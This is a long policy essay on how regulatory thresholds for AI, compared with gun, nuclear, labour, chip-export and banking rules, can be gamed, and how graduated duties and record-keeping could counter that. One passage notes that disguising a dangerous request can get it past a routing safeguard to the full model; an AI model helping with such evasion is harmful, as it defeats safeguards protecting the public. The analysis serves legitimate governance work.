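The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that can fire a projectile using an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also covers the frame or receiver of such a weapon, the part that holds the firing mechanism. Licensed dealers must run background checks on customers, and manufacturers must mark each gun with a serial number. Some companies sold kits of unfinished parts without background checks or serial numbers. According to the Supreme Court, police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 guns without serial numbers in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

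In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that applied the Gun Control Act to some gun parts kits and to some unfinished frames and receivers. To decide whether someone can "readily" complete a gun, officials consider the time, ease, expertise, equipment and expense involved. They also consider whether the missing parts are available, how much work remains and whether the work could ruin the product.

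The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole before ATF applied it to them, so the majority considered only whether the Act covered at least some of the products. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, gave the example of the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which someone who had never seen it before could make into a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools.

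Gorsuch argued that people often use the name of a manufactured thing for an unfinished version, as when a writer calls an incomplete manuscript a novel. The Act counts a starter gun as a weapon, even though someone has to alter it before it can fire a bullet. Gorsuch applied similar reasoning to frames that need only a few minutes' work. But the majority did not decide that every kit was covered, and accepted that some might need too much work to qualify.

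Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that a box of parts is not a weapon and an unfinished frame is not a frame. He added that when Congress wanted to regulate combinations of parts, as with machine guns, it had said so. Because owners can convert some ordinary AR-15 rifles into machine guns, he also worried that the majority's reasoning might one day let officials treat the rifles' receivers as machine-gun receivers, which are under much stricter rules. The majority replied that the government had disclaimed this reading. Justice Alito dissented mainly on procedure, objecting that the parties had not argued for the demanding test the majority used for challenges to a whole rule.

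The decision settles the easy cases, such as a kit that takes 21 minutes to assemble. It doesn't set a time beyond which conversion no longer counts as ready, and courts have sometimes interpreted such language in the government's favor. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that the similar phrase "readily restored" in the law on machine guns covered a gun that would take about eight hours to restore in a properly equipped machine shop. A list of factors lets officials deal with new products, but a manufacturer may not know whether its product is covered until a court decides.

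### A developer screens a new scaffold

An AI developer could adapt the nuclear procedure for a model that runs only on its own servers. Suppose the example model scored 48 on a test of cyberattack ability with a threshold of 60. The standard error was 3 points, and the testers expected the score to rise by 4 points before the next test, three months later. The decision rule described earlier adds this expected gain and a margin for measurement error to the score. The total is 48 + 4 + 4.9 = 56.9, so the model is below the threshold. The developer's written assessment, which lists the tools, prompts, inference budget and safeguards that the tests covered, takes the place of the nuclear plant's safety report.

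One month later, the developer wants to add a scaffold that keeps notes on failed attempts and tries again. The scaffold could help the model find flaws in software as well as fix them, so it might change the assessment's conclusions and needs a full evaluation. The developer repeats the test with the new scaffold, and the score rises to 50.

| The developer must seek review if the change would | Closest nuclear criterion | Result for the note-keeping scaffold |
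|---|---|---|
| Bring the model to the line, allowing for error and for gains expected before the next test | More than a minimal increase | Not met: 50 + 2.7 + 4.9 = 57.6 |
| Allow a kind of action that the assessment didn't consider | A different type of accident | Not met: the model has the same tools |
| Weaken a safeguard that the assessment relied on | A barrier's design limit | Not met: the monitoring system also reads the notes |
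| Replace a test with a less demanding one | A departure from a method of evaluation | Not met: the developer used the same tasks and scoring |

The 2.7 points are the part of the expected 4-point gain that falls in the remaining two months. The scaffold meets none of the criteria, so the developer can introduce it. The developer logs the scaffold's version, the scores from every run and the reason for each answer, and includes a summary in its next report to the regulator. The 24-month interval used in nuclear regulation would be far too long for AI, so these reports might be due every three months.

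After another month, the developer builds a scaffold that runs 20 copies of the model at once and lets them contact outside servers. The score rises to 54, and with one month left, the sum is 54 + 1.3 + 4.9 = 60.2. This is over the line, so the developer has to seek review before introducing the scaffold. The scaffold would need review even if the score had stayed at 50, because the assessment didn't cover contact with outside servers. Each scaffold raised the score by only a few points, but small gains can't accumulate unnoticed because the developer compares the total with a fixed line.

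The NRC's 10 percent rule would not work here because a tenth of the original 12-point gap is 1.2 points, much less than the standard error. The developer would need about 9,400 independent tasks in each test, instead of about 280, to distinguish a gain of that size from chance with z = 1.645. Engineers can calculate a radiation dose to within a small fraction of the limit, but nobody can yet measure a model's capabilities that precisely.

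SB 53 gives no California agency the power to approve a scaffold, so legislators would also have to create that power or require developers to use an independent reviewer. Company frameworks already list events that trigger new tests, but the company usually decides whether one has occurred. The San Onofre and Olympus duodenoscope cases are good reasons for an outsider to check a sample of the changes that developers log without review, including some they screened out at the start.

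A plan approved in advance could keep the number of reviews manageable. The developer might get approval for any scaffold that uses a stated list of tools and no more than 10 million tokens per task, provided it scores below 52 on the same test. Weekly updates within those limits would need only the test and a log entry. The plan would not cover contact with outside servers.

### Limits on use, and where the comparisons fail

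By analogy with air-pollution law, a regulator would test a hosted model with the largest inference budget that customers can buy, however little they normally use. AISI found that leading models can complete much longer cyber tasks when given a larger token budget. The classification would then remain valid if customers later used more of the available budget. A developer that wanted a lighter classification could accept a lower cap, which the regulator could verify from server logs. A promise in the terms of service that customers won't attack networks is more like Louisiana-Pacific's general cap on tons emitted, and shouldn't count. Even a token cap could be ineffective if customers can divide one task among several accounts.

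The screening procedure and enforceable limits on use don't work for models with open weights. The nuclear rule applies only to licence holders, who control a plant that nobody can copy. People who download a model have no licence, no safety report to compare their changes with, and no visits from inspectors. The original developer can't screen their changes or enforce a token cap on their computers.

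The firearms test is a better guide because it applies before the product leaves the seller. A regulator could ask what a competent team could build from the weights with, say, $1 million of computing, a month's work and the best public scaffolds. OpenAI tested a question of this kind when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks before release.

But a gun kit has one obvious finished product, whereas someone could turn a general model into a tutor, a programming assistant or a tool for breaking into networks. If the possibility of a harmful conversion were enough to trigger regulation, the law would cover almost every strong open model, much as Thomas feared that the majority's reasoning could extend to ordinary rifles. An AI rule would have to name the dangerous capability and state how much effort counts as "readily".

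Models can also become easier to convert over time, whereas a gun kit takes roughly the same work whenever someone opens it. Converting a model may take experts a month at release but a novice only an afternoon two years later, using methods and data that others have published. The test before release therefore has to include a forecast of how much easier conversion will become.

Changes by outsiders are a problem even when the weights stay on the developer's servers. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries made the faulty steam generators at the San Onofre nuclear plant, but the generators could not affect the plant until the licence holder installed them, so the licence holder had a clear occasion to screen the change. By contrast, a customer can connect a new scaffold to a hosted model without the developer doing anything. The developer sees the requests that reach the model, but not the software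 that sends them or what that software does with the answers. The developer can screen popular public scaffolds and require its largest customers to report their own, but it would still miss a small customer's private scaffold unless monitoring detected unusual use.

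## Detecting and deterring designs that stop just below the line

Reviewing changes to a model after its classification does not detect or deter a developer who planned from the start to stay just below the line. The developer's incentive to do so depends on how much it would gain from a larger training run and how much complying with the duties would cost.

### When stopping at the line pays

Suppose developers can train models with up to 10^26 FLOP, California's line, without taking on any duties, and that the duties cost $30 million. Each further 10^25 FLOP would earn a developer $5 million more than it costs, until the run reaches an ideal size beyond which extra compute isn't worth buying. A developer whose ideal run is 1.4×10^26 FLOP would gain $20 million by crossing the line, before paying for the duties, so it does better to stop at the line. If its ideal run is 1.8×10^26 FLOP, it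 would gain $40 million and should go ahead. The break-even point is 1.6×10^26 FLOP. If every developer makes this calculation, everyone whose ideal run is between 10^26 and 1.6×10^26 FLOP stops at the line, and nobody trains a model in that range.

The gain from extra compute usually shrinks as a run grows. If it is $5 million per 10 percent at the line and falls steadily to zero at the ideal size, it averages $2.5 million per 10 percent, and developers with ideal runs up to 120 percent over the line do better to stop below it. Cheap modifications that California doesn't count, such as scaffolding and longer reasoning, also make stopping more attractive. If they recover half of the lost value, stopping costs the developer half as much.

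The incentive to stop just below the line is weaker for a company that already has a model above it. The company has to maintain a safety framework anyway, so another model adds only the cost of its own report and assessments. If that cost is $5 million, the company gains by stopping below the line only if the training run it would otherwise choose is less than 10 percent over.

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued in 2024 that the EU's threshold encourages developers to get under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes this warning and reviews several techniques that can lower a model's counted compute while preserving its capabilities.

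### French firms with 49 employees

Economists have measured bunching most thoroughly in fields with thousands of firms or products. In France, a company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and meet several other requirements. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined tax records covering about 2.2 million firms a year between 1995 and 2007, though its main estimates use manufacturing firms in 2000. Far more firms had 49 employees than 50.

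To estimate how many firms a line has moved, researchers need to know how many would have been on each side without it. Garicano and colleagues used a power law found in many countries, in which the number of firms with n employees is roughly proportional to n^(−β). They estimated β at about 1.8, so without the duties there should be only about 4 percent fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49.

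On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line. The number of French firms of each size followed such a line up to about 45 employees, rose above it just before 50, and then dropped sharply. It stayed unusually low up to about 59 employees, then followed a lower line with the same slope. The surplus before 50 and the shortage after it reflect firms that stayed small to avoid the duties. The lower line reflects firms that accepted the duties but hired fewer people because each employee cost them more.

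Garicano and colleagues calculated from these features that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. This figure depends on an assumption about how efficiently firms can grow, and other values they tried for it gave estimates from 0.7 to 5.9 percent.

They also checked whether owners had divided their businesses into smaller companies. The drop at 50 appeared among independent firms as well as subsidiaries, so splitting could not explain all of it. But the drop was smaller when they counted each group of subsidiaries as one firm, which suggests that some owners had split their businesses.

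The spike at 49 employees later disappeared when *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form. Employers had supplied the headcounts in the tax records and had little to lose by getting them wrong. About half of the firms just below 50 employees had under-reported their size, but the share jumped to about 70 percent at 50. Errors were common everywhere, so the jump is the important evidence. Under-reporting by one employee also became more common at 50, by two employees at 51, and so on, as it would if firms were choosing whatever error brought them down to 49.

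These firms seem to have avoided duties by doing this, even though the law on works councils counted staff differently, in full-time equivalents. That count was hard to calculate and not public, so unions and staff often had only the declared figure. The share of companies that had a works council, or were trying to elect one, rose from about 25 to 60 percent when declared size passed 49.

A longer paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), found signs that the line had only limited effects on firms' growth and performance. This doesn't completely refute the earlier estimate, because Garicano and colleagues had noticed that the drop was weaker in payroll data and still got similar costs from those data. Their method depends mainly on the lower level of the curve above the line. But much of firms' apparent refusal to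 grow was deliberate under-reporting.

Under-reporting can also distort other evidence. Garicano and colleagues found unusually high investment per worker just below 50 employees, and took it as a sign that firms were buying machines instead of hiring. A firm with 55 workers that declares 49 would also appear to invest more per worker, because its investment is divided by too few people.

A regulator who finds many AI models with a declared compute of 9.8×10^25 FLOP could not tell from the declarations alone whether the developers stopped there or trained further and reported less. The regulator would need a separate source, such as cloud invoices, to distinguish the two.

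### Cars and fuel-economy ratings

Under the US Gas Guzzler Tax, a carmaker owes $1,000 for a new car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon but nothing if the rating is 22.5. The tax rises again below 21.5, 20.5 and so on. Fuel-economy labels round to the nearest whole number, so the displayed rating also improves at 21.5, 22.5 and so on. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that carmakers precisely manipulated their ratings to just qualify for the better tax band or label.

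The steps recur at every mile per gallon, so researchers can look for bunching without first estimating a complete curve. If carmakers ignored the steps, ratings ending in .4 and .5 should be about equally common. A surplus at .5 and a shortage at .4 would be hard to explain except by the rules. AI laws have only two main compute lines, at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so researchers can't make this comparison for AI models.

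### Nvidia's chips for China

The closest technical case is the American export controls of 7 October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. The bandwidth limit was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the rate of Nvidia's A100.

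By November, Nvidia was selling the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. An analyst quoted in a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune described it as a repackaged A100. Data Center Dynamics reported that Nvidia later also made the H800 by cutting the interconnect speed of its stronger H100 chip by about half.

Both chips were legal. Interconnect bandwidth matters when thousands of chips train a model together, but the A800 could still do as many calculations per second as the A100. The US government came to believe such chips could provide "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

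BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, removed interconnect bandwidth from the rule in October 2023. It kept the limit on total performance and added one on performance density, which it said was designed to pre-empt future workarounds. Total performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number processed. Performance density is total performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

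Density matters because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. CSET suggests that officials wanted to lower the performance limit from 4,800 to 1,600 for this reason, but that doing so alone would also have restricted discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips. Newer designs fit more performance into the same area, so a density limit separates them from the old ones. These are the resulting rules for data-centre chips:

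| Treatment | Total performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Full licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to the government | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Advance notice to the government | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The change brought the A800 and H800 under control, but Nvidia soon had replacements. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, published details of three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2, and wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the notice requirement begins. Its density is also low enough to avoid the other conditions.

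The H20 had much less computing power than the H100, so this time the rule did limit what Nvidia could sell. But its fast memory made it very useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth, which briefly revived the interconnect measure that BIS had dropped in 2023. In July the government said it would grant licences.

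The 2022 version covered a chip only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing whichever was easier to give up. Under the 2023 version, exceeding either the main performance limit or the combined limit on performance and density was enough, so a designer had to stay under both. An AI law that covers models only if they exceed a compute line and also have some second property would let developers avoid it by changing just one of the two, as Nvidia could in 2022.

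Extra measures also make a rule harder to follow. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), one commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 version. The bureau disagreed, but simplified some of the calculations. It also rejected a long delay before the new controls took effect, because buyers in China would have used six months to stockpile equipment. Advance notice of an AI threshold similarly gives developers time to train models before the law takes effect, if it exempts those models.

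### Whether AI models bunch

Public data can't show whether developers are stopping just below the compute thresholds, because so few publicly known models are above 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose a smooth curve fitted to models well away from California's line predicts 10 models between 6.25×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and another 10 between 10^26 and 1.6×10^26. A researcher instead finds 14 below the line and 6 above it, as if four developers had stopped short. If each of the 20 models were equally likely to be on either side, at least 14 would still fall below the line about 6 percent of the time. With the same proportions in a larger sample, 140 models below and 60 above, chance would be a very poor explanation.

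Errors in the compute figures make detection harder. Garicano and colleagues showed that when measured firm sizes are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6, the effect of the French law becomes almost invisible on a graph. Outsiders often have to estimate a model's compute from hints about its size, data and hardware, and their errors can easily be that large. The gap in the AI example is wider than the French one (60 percent of the line, against about 20 percent), so it would still be visible with somewhat more error.

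A useful dataset would give the exact compute of every large training run, including runs whose models were never released, with invoices or data-centre logs to check the figures developers report. Without the unreleased models, a researcher might mistake a commercial decision about what to sell for a decision about how much to train. The dataset would also record the planned size of each run and any later change to the plan.

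Comparing companies is a more promising way to study bunching below 10^26 FLOP than comparing models from before and after a law, because the line is older than any publicly known model of that size. California's duties are much heavier above $500 million in revenue, so if they cause bunching, it should be strongest among companies above that revenue that don't yet have a model over the line. If smaller companies cluster there just as much, the duties are probably not the reason. It would also help to look for clusters at sizes with no legal meaning, such as 5×10^25 FLOP, because developers may like round numbers or buy chips in standard quantities.

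Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below California's line, but he didn't say how close to it they were, so the disclosure isn't evidence of bunching. Anthropic also proposed a lower line, which a company trying to stay under the present one would be unlikely to do.

A model can fall below the line simply because training methods have improved. At the rate of progress estimated earlier, a developer that needed 1.5×10^26 FLOP to train a model last spring needs only half as much by winter, which puts the model below California's line even if the developer never considered the law. Efficiency gains could therefore explain any single model at 9.9×10^25 FLOP, though not a cluster of models there with almost none at 1.1×10^26.

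Even good evidence of bunching therefore proves little about an individual developer. In the example with 14 models below the line, four are there because of the law and ten would have been there anyway. If a regulator picked one of the 14 at random and accused its developer of avoiding the threshold, it would be wrong about 70 percent of the time.

Nvidia's case was clearer because the A800 could be compared with an almost identical product that differed in the regulated measure. Comparable evidence for an AI developer would be an internal plan for a training run of 1.3×10^26 FLOP, a forecast that the full run would be profitable, and a decision to shorten it after lawyers had estimated the cost of complying with the resulting duties. Shortening the run for that reason would still be lawful under SB 53.

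### Adding up related runs and companies

The law should count all the compute used to train a single model, even if the developer records the work as separate projects. A developer who does 1.3×10^26 FLOP of work on one model and records it as two projects hasn't given up any training, unlike one who stops at 9.8×10^25 FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting more of the work behind a model, including later training and the use of earlier models. They would count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. This exempts small changes but creates another threshold that developers can stay just below. California avoids this by counting all later training by the same developer.

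The chip rule adds up performance in a similar way. According to CSET, a manufacturer can't escape it by putting several weaker chips on one circuit board, because the limits apply to the board as a whole. The rule doesn't add up the performance of separate boards in a data centre, although large models are trained on many boards together. Officials had to choose a unit that a seller can inspect, and a seller can't know how many boards the customer will connect.

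For AI, a sensible unit is everything that contributed to the released model. A law could count all training on the model's weights and on any earlier model whose weights or outputs the developer used to make it. It shouldn't add up everything a company trains in a year. A company with one model for weather forecasts and another for customer service, each trained with 6×10^25 FLOP, has used 1.2×10^26 in total, but neither model makes the other more capable. Failed experiments are a harder case because they may have taught the developer a lot, yet they add nothing directly to the final weights. Including them would also make the total very hard to predict.

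The law also has to treat related companies as one. SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue together, but a corporate group could still split two stages of training between subsidiaries, and it is unclear whether the subsidiary running the second stage must count the compute used in the first. A clause that combines work by companies under common control would settle this. In France, the break at the threshold is weaker among corporate groups than among their subsidiaries, which suggests that groups do use subsidiaries to stay below it.

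BIS added a rule of this kind in 2023. CSET reports that exporters now need a licence to send controlled chips almost anywhere if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips through foreign subsidiaries, but they could still rent the same chips from a foreign cloud provider.

A common-control test doesn't cover independent companies that agree to divide the work. Their compute should be combined if they have a contract to produce one model or share the income from it. Strangers who each improve an open model have no such agreement, so regulators need a different solution for successive modifiers who each stay under the EU's one-third criterion.

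### Anti-avoidance clauses and a second measure

Drafters can't predict every way of dividing a project. Tax law often deals with this problem through a general anti-avoidance clause. A 2016 EU directive requires tax authorities to ignore arrangements that aren't genuine if one of their main aims is to gain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law. An arrangement isn't genuine if it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality.

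An anti-avoidance rule for AI could let a regulator ignore any division of training, ownership or record-keeping that has no substantial purpose except to stay below a threshold. The rule would work well against a subsidiary with no staff that exists only to hold half of a training run, but badly against a developer who claims to have found a more efficient method. Efficiency is a valid technical reason, such claims are often true, and engineers could argue for months about whether a change was worth making on technical grounds alone.

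A clause that covered every decision influenced by the threshold would also remove the main advantage of a bright line. Developers could no longer rely on the number, since a regulator might later object to their reasons for staying under it. It seems better to limit the clause to arrangements that leave the real amount of training unchanged, and to accept that developers may choose smaller runs to stay under the threshold.

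If that smaller model is still dangerous, the regulator needs another way to regulate it. The EU's designation power avoids the argument about intent, but the regulator first has to know that the model exists. The chip rule addresses that problem by requiring advance notice for chips just below the licence limits. An AI law could similarly require a short notice, giving the compute used and the main test results, for any model above, say, half the compute threshold. The notice would take little work to prepare, so few developers would shrink a model to avoid it, and the regulator would know which developers had models just below the threshold.

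### What bank cash-reporting law adds

American banks must report to the government any cash transaction of more than $10,000. A customer with $12,000 could try to avoid this by depositing $6,000 twice. To prevent this, banks must add together cash deposits that they know one person has made on the same day. They must also keep records of some smaller transactions, such as cashier's cheques bought with $3,000 or more in cash. Splitting transactions to avoid a report, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money was legally obtained.

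In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew that structuring was illegal, as well as that he intended to avoid a report. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and knew about the reporting rule, so he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each to avoid it. Congress removed the requirement to prove knowledge of illegality later the same year, so prosecutors now only have to prove the intention to avoid a report.

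Enforcement against structuring also harmed innocent people. In 2013 the tax authorities seized more than $35,000 from a family grocery in Michigan that often deposited slightly less than $10,000 because its insurance didn't cover larger amounts of cash in the shop. The government later dropped the case, and in 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money from illegal sources or money used to hide other crimes. The grocery's deposits looked like structuring, much as an efficient training run can look like one that someone cut short to avoid the law.

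For AI, cloud companies and data-centre operators could take the role of the banks. They already know which customers rent large amounts of computing, and they have less reason than the developer to understate it. A law could require them to keep usage records for any customer that buys more than 10^25 FLOP in a year, and to combine the usage of accounts they know belong to one group. Developers would log which runs contributed to each model and the planned size of each run. A company that owns its data centres would have no outside record-keeper, so an auditor would have to check its logs against chip purchases and electricity use.

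Penalties have to reflect what a company can save. In the earlier example, a developer who secretly splits a run avoids duties that would cost $30 million. If it has a one in four chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $120 million to make splitting unprofitable. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would deter very little on its own. Better records would help as much as larger fines. If they raised the chance of detection to three in four, a fine just over $40 million would be enough.

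The comparison with cash applies to splitting but not to stopping short. Two deposits of $6,000 put the same $12,000 in the bank as a single deposit would. But a developer that planned a training run of 1.3×10^26 FLOP and ended it at 9.8×10^25 never used the rest, so there is no hidden total for an inspector to find, and any penalty would be for a run that never took place.

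## Replacing one large jump in duties with graduated ones

A law can reduce what a developer gains by keeping a training run just below a threshold, though it can't sensibly punish the developer for choosing a smaller run. The gain is largest when every duty begins at the same threshold. If the duties begin in several steps, or grow with the amount of compute, crossing any single point adds less to the developer's duties.

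### One notch, three steps or a slope

In the earlier example, duties costing $30 million begin at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and each further 10^25 FLOP (10 percent of the threshold) earns a developer $5 million more than it costs. Developers therefore stop at the threshold unless their ideal run is more than 60 percent above it.

Suppose legislators split these duties into three parts that cost $10 million each and take effect at 1, 2 and 4 times 10^26 FLOP. Stopping at the first threshold now saves only $10 million, so it pays only for developers whose ideal run is up to 20 percent above it. A developer whose ideal run is 1.4×10^26 FLOP would lose $20 million by stopping there, so it would cross the threshold.

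Developers with ideal runs between 2×10^26 and 2.2×10^26 FLOP will also stop at the new second threshold, and those with ideal runs between 4×10^26 and 4.2×10^26 FLOP will stop at the new third one. The three ranges are together as wide as the single range they replace, so if ideal runs were spread evenly, just as many developers would hold back as before. But the largest cut would fall from 6×10^25 to 2×10^25 FLOP, and the total amount of training given up would fall by two-thirds. In practice, very large runs are rarer than smaller ones, so the steps would probably stop fewer developers as well.

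On a slope, the cost of the duties rises continuously. If it rises by $1 million for every 10^25 FLOP above the line, it reaches $30 million at 4×10^26 FLOP, the same as with the steps. If each extra 10^25 FLOP earns the developer $5 million, it keeps $4 million of that, so it has no reason to stop at the line. If extra compute becomes less valuable as the run grows, the developer makes the run slightly smaller than it would without the duties. For example, if the value of another 10^25 FLOP falls steadily from $5 million at the line to zero at 1.4×10^26 FLOP, the developer will stop at 1.32×10^26 FLOP, because beyond that point extra compute adds more to the cost of the duties than it earns.

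| Design | Ideal runs that stop at a line, in 10^26 FLOP | Cost of duties at 1.5×10^26 | Cost of duties at 3×10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notch | 1 to 1.6 | $30 million | $30 million |
| Three steps | 1 to 1.2, 2 to 2.2, 4 to 4.2 | $10 million | $20 million |
| Gentle slope | None | $5 million | $20 million |

A slope works only if it is gentle. If the cost rose by $7.5 million per 10^25 FLOP until it reached $30 million, then up to 1.4×10^26 FLOP, extra compute would cost more than it earned. Developers with ideal runs of up to 1.6×10^26 FLOP would stop at the line, as they do at a notch.

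The last two columns of the table show the drawback of graduation. With three steps, a model trained with 1.5×10^26 FLOP has only a third of the duties, measured by cost, that it has under a single line. Legislators could avoid this by keeping the full duties at 10^26 and starting the lighter ones lower, say at 2.5×10^25 and 5×10^25. But $10 million is a lot for a small run, and at the lowest line it would lead developers to stay below the line even if their ideal run was up to 80 percent above it. If the lowest step consisted of reporting that cost $1 million, that range would shrink to 8 percent. So the cheapest duties should come first, even if this makes the steps unequal.

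More thresholds also create more disputes about classification. The European Commission accepts compute figures that are accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer that reports 1.6×10^26 FLOP may have used anything from 1.12×10^26 to 2.08×10^26. The model is clearly above a threshold at 10^26, but it may or may not be above a second one at 2×10^26. A mistake about the second threshold, however, would change the cost of the developer's duties by only $10 million.

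Graduated duties help much less when models improve after they have been classified. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training improved one model's science answers as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have. A gain of that size would make a model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP perform better than unmodified models at all three thresholds, while its counted compute stayed below the first. Basing the steps on tested capability instead of compute would capture this change, provided somebody repeats the tests.

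### Chemicals, banks and French employers

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, has graduated its duties since 2007. A company that makes or imports at least 1 tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. The safety information it must supply depends on the tonnage band, and each band adds to the requirements of the bands below it.

| Tonnes a year | Examples of what the band adds |
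|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties, skin irritation, a test for mutations in bacteria |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day toxicity study and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day toxicity study and a study of development before birth |
| 1,000 or more | Longer studies of reproduction and a second species for the developmental study |

Animal studies are expensive, so it would make little sense to require all of them for a substance that one factory uses in small amounts. But tonnage doesn't measure how poisonous a substance is, so REACH also lets the EU restrict a dangerous chemical, or require companies to get authorisation to use it, whatever the quantity. The EU's power to designate AI models below 10^25 FLOP has the same purpose.

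The weak point of REACH has been checking registrations. Authorities found that many lacked information that their band required, and in 2020 the Commission raised the minimum share the agency must check in each band from 5 to 20 percent. A graduated AI law would have the same problem if companies filed documents at every tier and no one checked them.

International banking rules set graduated requirements for capital, which is easy to express as a number. The largest banks must fund themselves with extra capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Supervisors set this surcharge by scoring each bank on its size, complexity, cross-border business and links with other banks. A score of 130 to 229 means a surcharge of 1 percent of risk-weighted assets, and 230 to 329 means 1.5 percent. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets needs another $5 billion of capital if its score rises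 from 229 to 230.

Supervisors traditionally used year-end values for most of the figures. Markus Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2019) that large banks cut back the relevant activities at year-end, and that banks with more to gain cut back more. They warned that this could make banks look less important to the financial system than they were.

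In response, the Federal Reserve proposed in 2023 that American banks' scores be based on averages over the whole year, and that the surcharge rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. For the bank above, each step would then cost $1 billion. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, also proposed using averages. Smaller steps reduce the reward for a last-minute adjustment, and averages make the adjustment less effective.

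Training compute is a running total, so a developer can't lower it for one day, but other triggers are easier to manipulate. A company could set a low token limit on the day of a capability test and raise it afterwards, much as a bank can reduce its trading in December. A regulator could prevent this by classifying models by the highest limit offered to any customer during the year. An average would be the wrong measure, because one day of access to a dangerous capability may be enough to cause harm.

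France staggers the employment duties that begin at 50 employees. Under a 2019 law, some of these, including profit-sharing, apply only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five consecutive calendar years. If the firm falls below 50 for a single year, the duty lapses and the five years start again. Works councils become compulsory sooner, after 12 months.

If a duty costs the same amount every year, postponing it by five years lowers its present value by about 38 percent at a discount rate of 10 percent. The delay also protects firms that briefly exceed the threshold of 50 because of one large order. But a firm that would otherwise stay above the threshold can avoid the covered duties by shrinking below it for one year in every five.

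The record is still short. The new count began in 2020, so a firm that grew past 50 employees that year took on the postponed duties only in 2025, and the pandemic disrupted hiring in between. Earlier evidence is also hard to use as a baseline because many French firms that declared 49 employees had under-reported their size.

A delay of this kind could suit the revenue threshold in SB 53. A company would become a "large" developer after, say, two years above $500 million, instead of after one unusually good year. A delay would be a poor idea for capability thresholds, because a model that can help a novice make a weapon can do so from its first day of use.

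### What AI rules already grade

SB 53 has two steps, with light duties above 10^26 FLOP and heavier ones for developers that also have more than $500 million in revenue. According to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act also lets large developers use several tiers when they describe their own capability thresholds.

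The EU AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally enters the lower tier if it was trained with 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The systemic-risk duties begin at 10^25 FLOP. These duties make up most of the burden, so a developer with a model at 9×10^24 FLOP still faces a large jump in duties at the upper threshold.

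Companies also grade access to models. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards in Fable 5 that send some requests to a weaker model. A customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet gets the full model, while a question about a sensitive subject may go to the weaker one. If the safeguards redirect a harmless request by mistake, the customer still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality. However, the arrangement depends on software sorting the requests correctly, and someone who can disguise a dangerous request gets the full model.

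Another method is to give the strongest capabilities only to people whom the developer or government has checked. Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation propose a public version of this. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe three tiers:

- Models for learning have deliberately limited capabilities, and anyone can use them anonymously.
- Models for research and development may require users to register and identify themselves, with stricter controls as capability rises.
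- Models at or near the frontier are available only to vetted organisations, with full records of use.

An independent body would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The system would go in the highest tier that any of these four factors indicates. This makes it hard to hide a dangerous system behind one reassuring measure, but an error in a single factor can put a system in too high a tier. If each factor had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly putting a harmless system in the top tier, about 34 percent of harmless systems would end up there.

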